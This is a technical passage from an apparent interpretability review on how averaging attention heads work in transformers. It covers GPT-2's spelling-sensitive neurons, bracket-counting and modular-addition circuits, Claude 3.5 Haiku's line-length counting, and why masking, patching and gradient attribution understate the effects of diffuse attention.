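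To find neurons that respond to context, *Positional kernels of attention heads* keeps those with a token contribution above 5.0, which leaves about 100 of the layer's 3,072. Gibson later applied the threshold to the 20th-largest contribution, so that a single outlier token couldn't qualify a neuron. Most of the selected neurons have token lists with a recognisable topic, such as astronomy, Christianity, law enforcement or Java programming. But the published lists probably look tidier than the full set, because Gibson had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, label them. The prompt already described the numbers as evidence for classifying the text, and it included an instruction to leave out neurons with many "glitch tokens" or offensive associations.

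### The spelling neuron

Neuron 704 is the clearest example. The tokens that push it up most include "favour", "centre", "Labour", "BBC" and "£", and those that push it down most include "favor", "center", "Texas" and "GOP". It separates Commonwealth from American English, a distinction a model needs to continue a text in the right spelling. The neuron did not fire on the calibration text, so this list of tokens can't have come from there. Another neuron, 300, also detects British text but writes to the residual stream in the opposite direction. According to *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2*, the two may partly cancel so that their total output doesn't become too large.

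Researchers often interpret a neuron by collecting the texts on which it fires most strongly. For neuron 704, these are mainly price lists full of "£" signs, and automated methods based on such examples have mislabelled it as a finance or currency neuron. Because the circuit averages over the context, the neuron fires most strongly when a text repeats the token with the largest contributions, so a page of prices activates it more than ordinary British prose does. The strongest examples also leave out the American tokens, which are half of what the neuron responds to.

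### What averaging does to evidence

An example with invented numbers shows how such a neuron adds up its evidence. Suppose "colour" contributes +6, "centre" and "BBC" +5 each, "program" −4, and every other token zero. The head has a uniform kernel, so it averages the contributions of all the tokens.

| Text | Sum of contributions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, each of the four words once | 12 | 0.12 |
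| 1,000 tokens, each of the four words once | 12 | 0.012 |
| 1,000 tokens, each of the four words ten times | 120 | 0.12 |

A uniform averaging head measures what share of the text is British. The same four words therefore count a tenth as much in a text ten times as long, and the head produces the same result for the first and third texts.

GPT-2's six heads dilute evidence differently because their kernels decay with distance. If the weight falls by a factor of $e$ every 50 tokens, a "BBC" 10 positions back adds about 0.08 to the average and one 200 positions back adds about 0.002. Once the text is a few hundred tokens long, its total length hardly matters. For the first 50 to 100 tokens, the marker that opens the text also takes up a disproportionate share of the attention. While the marker has half the weight, every other token counts about half as much as it otherwise would.

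### How well the account holds up

Gibson tested the approximation on 1,000 web texts by replacing the token at each position with "the", running the model, and measuring how much the six heads actually contributed to a neuron's input. The median correlation with the predicted contribution was 0.95, and the approximation left a median of 14% of the variance unexplained. A correlation of 0.95 would leave only about 10% unexplained after the best rescaling, so some of the error is probably a consistent shift or wrong scale. The frozen denominators caused this kind of error with the Bible, where they led to systematic underestimates.

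The earlier version of the circuit usually matched the model on whether a neuron would fire, but it had errors of about ±0.5 at single positions. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* points out that how much these errors matter depends on later layers. The errors will largely cancel if later heads average the neuron's activations over many positions, but if later layers use the exact values, the account is missing something they depend on.

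These tests check an intermediate quantity but don't test the circuit causally. A causal test would replace the six heads' real output with the formula's output while the model runs and check whether the model's predictions change.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* reports the closest experiment, though it uses a different approximation. It replaces a head's attention with its average over a corpus for each pair of token types. In three Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, replacing every head's attention this way for frequent query tokens left the loss on real text unchanged early in training. The loss began to diverge from the original model's around the time induction heads appear, and the gap then grew. Average attention patterns are therefore enough for a model early in training, but not for a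 fully trained one. The experiment replaced all heads together, so it doesn't show whether replacing only the contextual heads in a trained model would leave the loss unchanged.

The same work gives some reason to doubt that one query token can represent the others. It used the averaged patterns to predict each token type's average vector at every layer, and the predictions for GPT-2, Gemma-2 and Qwen-3 were worse when all query tokens shared one pattern. That result covers all heads, and contextual heads may depend less on the query than most. But Gibson's accuracy figures apply only to "the", and most positions in a text hold another token. Heads 0 and 2 seem to vary most with the query.

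### Later layers

In the first layer, the vector at a key position contains only a token and its position. From the second layer on, it also contains whatever earlier layers wrote there, so a list over the vocabulary no longer covers everything a head could average. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* describes many second-layer heads as almost purely positional. Their attention is even easier to describe than that of first-layer heads, but their output is harder to describe. Such a head might average word pairs that the local heads have joined, or smooth out noise in the first layer's context neurons.

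One can estimate kernels in later layers by averaging a head's keys at each position over about 500 texts. These kernels are less trustworthy, because later layers may track positional information that depends on the text, such as the number of the current sentence. The weighted sum still describes the head correctly, but each term now needs its own explanation.

### Models with rotary embeddings

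Most current language models don't add a position vector at all. They use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which split each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly and others slowly. With $\Delta = i - j$, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \sum_f \lVert q_f \rVert\, \lVert k_f \rVert \cos(\omega_f \Delta + \phi_f),$$

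where $\omega_f$ is the speed of pair $f$ and $\phi_f$ is the angle between query and key in that pair before rotation. Distance and content now sit inside the same cosine, so the exponentiated score doesn't factor into a position part and a content part. In principle, a head could prefer one token to another at even positions and reverse the preference at odd ones. After a preliminary look at Pythia models, which use RoPE, Gibson could not rule out something of this kind. (Models that simply add a distance penalty to the score, such as those with ALiBi embeddings, fit the kernel analysis even better than GPT-2.)

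*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) illustrates the difference between ALiBi and RoPE heads. Setting the content part of the scores to zero in an ALiBi head leaves a decaying kernel, but setting the queries and keys to zero in a RoPE head leaves uniform attention, because nothing remains to rotate. A RoPE head can therefore have a kernel only relative to its typical queries and keys.

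A head's queries and keys seem to vary little. *TriAttention* (2026), a method for saving memory in long texts, measured how tightly a head's queries cluster before rotation, on a scale where 1 means they all point the same way. About 90% of heads in Qwen3-8B scored above 0.95, with nearly the same results on mathematics, code and conversation. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) also found tight clusters of queries and keys in Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B and OLMo-7B. If one replaces every query and key with the average for its head, the formula above depends only on $\Delta$, and its softmax is a positional kernel.

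But these kernels leave out a lot. In *TriAttention*, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.72 for the first head of Qwen3-8B, which means the prediction explained about half of the variance. The mean correlation over heads was above 0.5 in each of three models, and a correlation of 0.5 explains only a quarter. Each correlation also covered only a handful of distances (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), and the softmax magnifies the prediction's errors. These models clearly retrieve specific tokens, so tight clustering can't mean that 90% of heads ignore content. Small departures from the average query and key must be enough for retrieval.

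A head that ignores content also doesn't have to average the context. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) studies RoPE heads whose queries and keys are nearly identical for all tokens, and whose attention concentrates at one fixed distance. In these heads, the medium- and high-speed rotations reinforce one another at that distance. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* suggests that averaging heads would instead rely on the slowest rotations, which barely change over a few hundred tokens.

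*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) calls a head positional if exchanging the key vectors leaves the scores at each position unchanged, and symbolic if the scores move with the vectors. The paper proves that a head can be both only if its attention is uniform. In Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 models, symbolic behaviour was associated with slow rotations and positional behaviour with faster ones. Nearly uniform attention was associated with the fastest rotations, contrary to the suggestion in the earlier post. However, the paper's measure averages attention over blocks of tokens, which could hide rapid oscillations and make attention look more uniform than it is.

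*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) later gave some support to Gibson's worry about preferences that change with position. According to the paper, strong fast-rotating components can reverse which tokens a head prefers over a long context, while weak ones leave the head unable to distinguish neighbouring positions. Beyond some context length, a head must have at least one of these problems. The frozen-denominator method needs one fixed contribution per token, so it would fail if the head's preferences reversed in this way.

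Some models rotate only part of each query and key, which allows a cleaner test. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) examines a head that finds the opening bracket matching a closing one. In this head, 64 of 256 dimensions rotate. Its highest weight fell on the right bracket in 17.6% of cases, compared with 15.3% using only the unrotated dimensions and 0.04% using only the rotated ones. Swapping in the key of a different type of bracket from the same position in another text cut the attention there by 65.5%, so the attention clearly depended on content. This head retrieves one token instead of averaging many, but the same swap could be tried on a contextual head. If the kernel account is right for that head, the swap should change its attention very little.

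## Which counting and averaging circuits have been worked out in full?

Researchers have got furthest with averaging heads that track a quantity they could define in advance, such as the number of open brackets or the length of the current line. Every account of these heads still leaves part of the computation unexplained. GPT-2's contextual heads, by contrast, average a separate vector for each of about 50,000 tokens, and nobody knew in advance what those averages would be for.

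### What equal weights can compute

Suppose a head gives every key position the same score, so each of $n$ positions gets a weight of $1/n$. If its OV circuit writes 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token, and the text has $k$ opening brackets, the output is $k/n$. As with the British spellings earlier, this is the proportion of opening brackets, not their count.

A marked first token provides the missing information. With $n$ other tokens in the text, the marker gets a weight of $1/(n+1)$. If the OV circuit writes the marker's contribution in a direction of its own, later layers can read $1/(n+1)$ there and work out the length. The same head can track nesting depth by writing +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one:

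| Text after the marker | Depth | Head's average | Weight on the marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| `((` | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| `(()` | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| `(()(` | 2 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| `(()()` | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| `(()())` | 0 | 0 | 1/7 |

Dividing the average by the marker's weight gives the depth in every row. But a transformer has no division operation, so an MLP has to approximate it, which gets harder as the text grows. Between 1,000 and 1,001 tokens, the marker's weight changes by only about 0.000001. Checking whether the brackets balance is easier because it needs no division. The average must be zero at the end and never negative before that, and it has the same sign as the depth at any length.

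Theorists study an idealised version called average-hard attention, in which a head averages equally over all positions tied for the highest score. *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention* (2023) shows that such heads can recognise majority (whether a string has more 1s than 0s), which heads that must pick a single position cannot do. According to *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), average-hard attention can't solve anything outside TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits with majority gates can solve. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) notes that these results may not carry over to softmax attention, whose attention weights are never exactly zero, and proves instead that softmax transformers can carry out a more restricted counting logic. These proofs show only that suitable parameters exist, so finding out what a trained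 network does requires examining its internals.

### Redwood Research's bracket classifier

Redwood Research analyzed a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced, and used it as a test case for causal scrubbing. The model has three layers with two heads each, and its heads can attend to both earlier and later positions. It is 99.99% accurate on random strings.

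The averaging happens in one head of the first layer. At each position, this head spreads its attention roughly evenly over that position and everything after it. Its OV circuit writes in almost exactly opposite directions for opening and closing brackets (cosine similarity −0.995), so the output records the proportion of opening brackets in the rest of the string. Redwood's researchers proposed that the rest of the network uses this proportion as follows:

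1. The MLPs in the first two layers turn the proportion into yes-or-no answers. At the first bracket, they check whether it is exactly one half, which means the whole string has equal numbers of each bracket. At every position, they check that it is no more than one half. If it is higher anywhere, some opening bracket is never closed.
2. One head in each of the last two layers copies the answer about equal numbers to the position where the model gives its verdict.
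3. The last layer's other head checks that the second test succeeded at every position.

Causal scrubbing swaps activations between strings, and its score is the share of the model's performance that remains. A score of 100% means the loss matches the intact model's, and 0% means it matches the loss after the model's outputs are shuffled among the strings.

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
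|---|---|---|
| Two heads report equal numbers, one head reports the test at every position | 88% | 88% |
| The equal-numbers heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 93% | 91% |
| In addition, those heads rely on the averaging head's output at the first bracket | 88% | 87% |
| Alternatively, the other head relies on a separate test result from each position | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with a more accurate description of the averaging | 84% | 88% |
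| Both detailed accounts together | 72% | 82% |

The claim that the averaging head passes on a proportion did well, but on a test that could not have penalised a wrong account of the head by much. The researchers split the head's output into a part predicted from the proportion and a remainder. When they scrambled the remainder, the score stayed at 88%. But in this part of the network, even replacing the head's whole output with its output on a random string only reduced the score to 84%.

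The breadth of the attention also lowered the score for the position-by-position account. The head still puts small weights on earlier positions, and these change the average. Correcting for this raised the score from 77% to 84%. Small stray weights rarely matter in a lookup head, but they matter here because an averaging head's output depends on all of its weights.

The combined score of 72% overstates how well the account does. It corresponds to a loss of 1.22, whereas a model that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced, roughly the share that were, would have a loss of 0.57. The scrubbed model is still right more often than one that always answers "unbalanced" (82% against 74%), so the account clearly captures part of what the model does. The loss is high because the scrubbed model remains very confident when it is wrong. Causal scrubbing is also a particularly harsh test of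 the third step, since it draws the inputs at up to 40 positions from separate strings and a single false alarm is enough to change the answer.

So although the algorithm is simple, the account of how this network implements it is only approximately right.

### A bracket counter in a model trained on code

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues looked for circuits in small OpenAI models trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They forced most of each model's weights to zero during training, which made circuits about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. One task was to close a list with `]` if it was flat and with `]]` if it was nested.

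In the model Gao and colleagues examined, head 125 in layer 2 does the averaging. Its query is nearly zero and its keys are the same at every position, so the softmax gives all tokens about the same weight. A single channel of its OV circuit is active at opening brackets. The head averages this channel over the whole context and writes the result to residual stream channel 1249. Gao and colleagues interpret the size of that activation as the nesting depth.

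Head 80 in layer 4 then uses the depth as its query. The head has a strong attention sink and does almost nothing in a flat list, where the scores for ordinary tokens stay far below the sink's. In a nested list, the larger query raises those scores far above the sink's, and the head promotes `]]`. The softmax thus allows a small change in a broad average to switch a second head from idle to active.

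If the account is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one, because the proportion of opening brackets shrinks as the text gets longer. One can test this from the model's outputs alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.15. A nested list of 10 tokens with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2, which is above the threshold, so it gets the right ending. If the list grows to 40 tokens with no new brackets, the average falls to 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for a flat list of 10 tokens with one bracket.

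Gao and colleagues found this failure, which they call context dilution. The full model, not just the extracted circuit, wrongly closed long nested lists with a single bracket, and the errors followed the activation of channel 1249. They also made the model treat a flat list as nested by putting unmatched opening brackets in a code comment before it. The model's measure of depth is the density of opening brackets in everything it has read so far.

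This is probably the best evidence for any averaging circuit, since the researchers used the mechanism to predict a surprising error and then observed it. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary dense models of similar ability. That is consistent with dense models averaging too, but doesn't prove it, because a head that looks up brackets would also attend less sharply in a long enough list.

The diagram of the circuit, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, makes it look slightly simpler than it is. The six channels it uses have 283 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons with another 1,217 connections, and they doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without data chosen for the task. They tested their circuits by replacing everything else with its average activation, and say that full confidence would require some form of causal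 scrubbing.

### Modular addition with equal attention

Averaging can also change which algorithm a network learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, that is, to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. They let the attention weights depend on the input, as usual, in some networks and fixed them to be equal in others.

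Both kinds of network often place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. A network with learned attention can add the angles of two numbers, just as a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm. It requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which learned attention can do because its weights depend on the input tokens.

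Equal weights can only add the two points together. On a 12-hour face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. The numbers 8 and 8 have the same sum as 1 and 3, since 16 is 4 modulo 12, and their midpoint is at 8, directly opposite 2. Every pair whose sum is 4 has its midpoint somewhere on the line through 2 and 8. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, and it can ignore the side by taking absolute values, which is easy for an MLP. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the lines divide the circle into slices. If neighbouring numbers are an angle $w$ apart, the midpoint is

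$$\frac{\mathbf{E}_a + \mathbf{E}_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The vector in brackets gives the line, which depends only on the sum. The factor in front gives the distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

This again predicts failure for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because they average to the centre, where all the lines cross. On the clock face, 1 and 7 have the same average position as 2 and 8, although their sums differ. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs average to a very short vector. When Zhong and colleagues let a network with equal attention use only one of its circles, its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, and to 32.8% overall. The network normally avoids these errors by using several circles with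 the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is opposite on one circle isn't opposite on the others. With three circles, its accuracy reached 91.4%.

With a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Zhong and colleagues trained other networks whose attention mixed learned and equal weights. As the learned share rose, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher share.

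Most of the networks that learned the task fit neither the Clock nor the Pizza description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The other algorithms remain largely unexplained. Clock and Pizza may also be more alike than they seem. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) found that one simple formula describes the neurons after the attention layer well, whether the attention is equal or learned.

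The averaging here also covers only two numbers. It clearly shows what the MLP can recover from an average, but it gives little help in explaining an average over hundreds of tokens.

### Adding up evidence about a hidden state

Many averaging heads give more weight to recent tokens. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason this can be correct and calculates how fast the weights should fall with distance.

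They trained small transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each step. Their process had three states and three tokens, and each state favoured a different token. Predicting the next token requires estimating the probability of each hidden state from the tokens so far. These probabilities are called a belief state, and *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) had already shown that transformers trained on such data represent belief states.

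The exact calculation proceeds one token at a time, and each update starts from the previous belief. A single attention layer can't do this, because it reads all the tokens at once. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore wrote down a version in which every token contributes independently:

$$b_d = \pi + \sum_{s \le d} \bigl[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\bigr].$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability of each state before seeing any tokens, $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$, and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. Each term in the sum is the change that one token alone would justify in the estimate. Older tokens are weaker evidence about the current state because the process may have changed state since. If it moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$ per step, a token $n$ steps back keeps a fraction $(1-3x)^n$ of its value as evidence. With $x = 0.15$, that is 55% after one step,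 30% after two and 5% after five.

The trained heads did almost exactly this. Their attention barely depended on which tokens were present, and it fell with distance at the calculated rate. The OV circuit wrote in a different direction for each of the three tokens, and these directions pointed to the corners of the triangle that represents the possible beliefs. Gibson's account of GPT-2's contextual heads has the same structure, a positional kernel combined with a fixed vector for each token. But Gibson had to measure the kernel, while Piotrowski and colleagues could derive it from the process that generated the data.

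They could also predict when one head would not be enough. If $x$ is greater than 1/3, then $1-3x$ is negative, and the evidence from successive tokens should alternate in sign. With $x = 0.45$, for example, a token one step back counts against the state that favours it, and a token two steps back counts for that state. One head can't do this because attention weights can't be negative, and models with a single head did perform worse. In models with two heads, one head covered the even distances and the other covered the odd distances. Their OV circuits wrote in opposite directions, so the alternating rule is visible only when both heads are combined.

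The account is most accurate when the tokens are moderately informative about the state. It also covers only the attention layer. The MLP then turns the sum of independent contributions into something close to the exact belief state, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't have a complete description of how. The correspondence between theory and weights also fails when the first layer has many heads, as it does in nearly all language models.

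These heads aren't very diffuse either. For weights that fall by a factor $r$ per step in a long sequence, the effective number of positions is about $(1+r)/(1-r)$, which is 3.4 for $r = 0.55$. A process that changed state more slowly would need broader attention, with an effective number of about 12 for $x = 0.05$.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Claude 3.5 Haiku is the only large commercial model in this group. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how it continues text with a fixed line width, where it must predict a line break if the next word won't fit. The model receives tokens of varying length rather than characters, so it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits in the remaining space.

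The heads that make the comparison, called boundary heads, have sharp attention patterns. When the current line is nearly full, they attend to the previous newline token, which carries information about line width. Their QK circuits match a character count with a slightly larger line width. Several such heads respond at different distances from the end of the line, and together they give a fairly precise estimate of the space left.

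The heads that do the counting attend more broadly. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the idea with a toy head that uses the previous newline as an attention sink. Each token since the newline gets a fixed weight, say 0.1, and the newline gets the rest. The newline adds nothing to the output, and every other token adds its length in characters multiplied by its weight. Tokens of 4, 5 and 3 characters then give 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.2, a tenth of the true total. A fourth token takes its weight from the newline and leaves the first three weights unchanged, so the output keeps growing with the line. This lets the head track a count rather than a proportion, but only until the newline's weight runs out after ten tokens.

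Claude 3.5 Haiku's heads count the characters in a line more roughly. The paper describes one first-layer head, L0H1, in most detail. For about the first four tokens of a line, the head attends to the newline, and its output indicates a count of 5 to 20 characters. After that, it spreads its attention over roughly the last four to eight tokens. By the time it no longer attends to the newline, about eight tokens have passed, and its output indicates about 40 characters. In between, it mixes the two outputs in proportion to its attention. The OV circuit lowers the 40-character estimate if the attended tokens are short and raises it if they are long.

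A single head of this kind gives a poor count, but other heads switch away from the newline at different points in the line. The summed output of five heads in the first layer predicts the true count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Heads in the second layer repeat the process with the first estimate as an additional input, and 11 heads from the two layers together reach 0.97. The resulting counts lie along a curve in a six-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, with neighbouring counts next to each other.

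Gurnee and colleagues tested this representation causally. Removing the six dimensions increased the model's loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the count in one prompt with the average activation for another count changed whether the model broke the line. They also disrupted the counting by inserting the string `@@` into ordinary prose. Some of the heads normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in git diffs, which show code changes, they attend to `@@` instead. The inserted `@@` drew their attention away from the newline and disrupted the line-break prediction. Most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

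These interventions show that the model uses the count and that the heads depend on the newline. They give less evidence about the rule for L0H1, which was derived from that head's weights and average attention. A direct test would replace the five heads with their simplified rules and check whether the model still breaks lines in the right places. The account also ignores the MLPs, because the heads affect the count about four times as much as the MLPs do.

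Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate. It might take the longest line or a weighted average of recent ones. Finding out would be a good test of circuit methods, because averaging over lines would require attention across a much longer stretch of text.

It isn't clear how far the finding generalises. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* compared several open models on the same task and found that size alone doesn't determine how well they predict line breaks. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fine-tuned a model to arrange its counts along an idealised helix. Its line breaks were then off by an average of 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after fine-tuning on the task itself, so the idealised helix evidently misses something that matters for accuracy.

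### What the successful cases have in common

In each of these cases, the researchers could calculate the correct value of the relevant quantity at every position, whether it was nesting depth, a modular sum, the probability of a hidden state or the length of a line. They could therefore search the network for that value and measure how well a proposed circuit computes it. The tasks are also narrow, and the models, apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, are tiny or trained in an unusual way.

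Ordinary language models seem to use messier circuits, even for closing brackets. *Failure by Interference* examined how models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters do this, and found many heads and neurons that each make their own prediction. Some are reliable on a wide range of inputs and others regularly promote the wrong token, and the model makes a mistake when the unreliable ones outweigh the reliable ones. A description of one averaging head and one threshold head would leave out most of this. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem by training their models to be sparse. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) also explained a large fraction of single weights in such models, but not in dense ones.

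Most of these circuits also average over few positions. L0H1 averages four to eight tokens, the modular addition networks average two numbers, and the hidden-state heads at $x = 0.15$ have an effective number of about three. Only the two bracket circuits average over all available positions, which is at most 40 brackets in Redwood's model. In both, each token contributes to a single number. If a head averages a thousand tokens and writes in a hundred directions, we can know that it averages without knowing which of those directions matter or what they represent.

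Explaining a broad head in a large model without knowing in advance what it computes would be a harder test. Gurnee and colleagues came close to this situation even with line breaks. They first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching alone and made little progress, partly because they hadn't realised that the model represents the line width separately from the current character count. They worked this out only after learning from sparse features what to look for.

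## Why do ablation and patching say less when attention is spread out?

Patching can fail on a broad head even when researchers know what they are looking for. Most experiments change one thing at a time, and in a head that averages many tokens, no single token makes much difference. If a head averages 1,000 tokens equally and two prompts differ in one of them, the head's two outputs differ by only a thousandth of the difference between those tokens' vectors. The usual pairs of prompts, which swap one name or landmark, reveal little about such a head. Removing a token from the attention pattern can reveal even less, because the softmax redistributes its weight to the remaining tokens, which partly offsets the loss.

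### What masking one key does

To mask a key position, researchers set its score to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. If the position had weight $a$, the softmax denominator shrinks to a fraction $1-a$ of its old value, so every other weight grows by a factor of $1/(1-a)$. Write $h$ for the head's output before masking, $h'$ for its output afterwards, and $v_k$ for the transformed vector at the masked position. Then

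$$h' = \frac{h - a\,v_k}{1-a}, \qquad h' - h = \frac{a}{1-a}\,(h - v_k).$$

The effect of masking a position depends on the position's weight and on how far its vector is from the average the head outputs. If the vector equals that average, masking the position changes nothing, however much weight it had.

Suppose two keys each have an attention weight of 0.45 and carry the same information, which contributes 1 to the output per unit of weight. The other keys share the remaining 0.10 and contribute nothing, so the output is 0.90. Masking one of the two keys raises the other's weight to 0.45/0.55, so the output falls only to 0.82. Masking both lowers it to 0. The two single-key effects add up to 0.16, although the two keys together produce the whole 0.90.

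| Identical keys sharing a weight of 0.90 | Output after masking one | Sum of the single effects | Effect of masking all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.890 | 0.099 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.899 | 0.091 | 0.90 |

With 100 keys, masking any one of them changes almost nothing. For a large group of identical keys with total weight $W$, the single effects add up to about $1-W$ of the joint effect, which is 10% for the group in the table but 70% for a group that holds only 0.3 of the weight. So the single effects fall short of the joint effect because the keys are redundant, not because attention is spread over many of them. If a head averages 1,000 unrelated vectors, masking one changes the output very little, but that change is close to what the token contributed.

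The shortfall also disappears if researchers remove a key's contribution but keep the attention weights fixed. Each of the two keys then accounts for 0.45. Attribution graphs fix the weights too, but they can't explain why the head attended to those keys. Redundancy is mainly a problem for experiments that change scores, keys or queries to learn why the head attended where it did.

### Self-repair inside the softmax

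Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this effect *attention self-repair*. They show that it also misleads gradients, which researchers often use as a cheap substitute for ablation because one backward pass through the network estimates the effect of every component. Let $z$ be the logit of interest and $g_j$ the rate at which it rises with the attention weight on position $j$. The gradient for an attention score is

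$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_{ij}} = A_{ij}\sum_{k \ne j} A_{ik}\,(g_j - g_k).$$

If all the positions with substantial weight contribute the same thing, their differences $g_j - g_k$ are zero and the gradient nearly vanishes, because raising one position's score takes weight from others that make the same contribution.

Attention self-repair happens inside a single head and requires no learned backup, because it follows from the attention weights having to sum to 1. In the better-known kind of self-repair, a backup head in a later layer becomes active when an earlier head fails. Holding all later heads at their original outputs would stop the backups from compensating, but the softmax in the masked head would still redistribute its weight.

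Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. They counted a case if at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and made nearly the same contribution. This threshold leaves out the most diffuse heads, because a head that attends evenly to 1,000 tokens gives each a weight of 0.001. They checked the effect by ablating the two largest scores together and separately, so they measured it for pairs of tokens rather than groups of hundreds.

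Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), changes the backward pass in three ways:

- It recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2, which flattens the weights. If a third key holds the remaining 0.10 in the two-key example, the weights change from 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 to about 0.40, 0.40 and 0.19. The third key contributes something different, and its larger share stops the gradient from vanishing.
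- It treats the normalisation factors as constants, because normalisation otherwise amplifies the remaining components when one is removed.
- It halves gradients where two quantities that depend on the same input are multiplied. If an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180. Removing the input loses 180, but the ordinary gradient counts the loss once through the query and once through the key, and estimates 360.

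Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a public benchmark for finding circuits, using four models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 8B. The main score compares a circuit's performance with the full model's over a range of circuit sizes. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier gradient method that ran on every task and 0.27 for random circuits. On multiple-choice questions in a small Qwen model, GIM scored 2.47, while patching each connection separately scored only 0.85. Patching measures the effect of each connection directly, so its low score suggests that these individual effects are the wrong quantity for finding circuits, not just that gradients estimate them badly. On one GPT-2 task, however, patching did slightly better than GIM (2.30 against 2.24).

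Scores above 1 mean that the circuits outperformed the full model, so a high score shows that a method finds helpful components but doesn't show that its circuits behave like the model. On a second measure, the distance between circuit and model, GIM only matched the best earlier method. The softmax correction seems to matter least of the three corrections. Edin and colleagues removed each one in turn on the related task of scoring how much each input token matters. On one question-answering dataset, removing the softmax correction changed the main score by at most 0.06 in each of five models, while removing the normalisation correction cut it by more than 0.2 in four of them.

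The temperature correction can't help with the most diffuse heads, because equal scores give equal weights at any temperature. Edin and colleagues also acknowledge that the joint effect isn't always the right one to estimate. If a change to an early layer would affect only one of several interacting scores, the single effect is correct, but GIM calculates the effect as if all of them would change.

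### Weak edges and blurred positions

Even when single effects add up correctly, pruning can remove them. Suppose one head adds 1.0 to a feature through 1,000 tokens that contribute 0.001 each, and another adds 0.3 through one token. If researchers drop every edge weaker than 0.01, they lose the 1.0 and keep only the 0.3. They could instead keep the strongest edges that together make up 80% of the total, but that would take 741 edges, too many to read as an explanation.

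Many automatic methods avoid having so many edges by treating each head as one component and adding up its scores across all positions in the text. This helps with averaging heads because a thousand weak contributions become one strong one, but it also hides which tokens mattered and lets contributions of opposite sign cancel. In a text that mixed British and American spelling, for example, the contributions to GPT-2's spelling neuron might add up to almost nothing.

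*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) measured how the method of combining scores across positions changes the ranking of edges in GPT-2 Small. It used a standard task, indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The first comparison was between letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions and adding up their absolute values. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%, compared with 3.9% when the same ranking was applied to different subsets of the data. The second comparison was between ranking edges by their total absolute score and by their largest score at any position. The top 1% differed by 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for the control, because edges with small effects at many positions displaced edges with a large effect at one.

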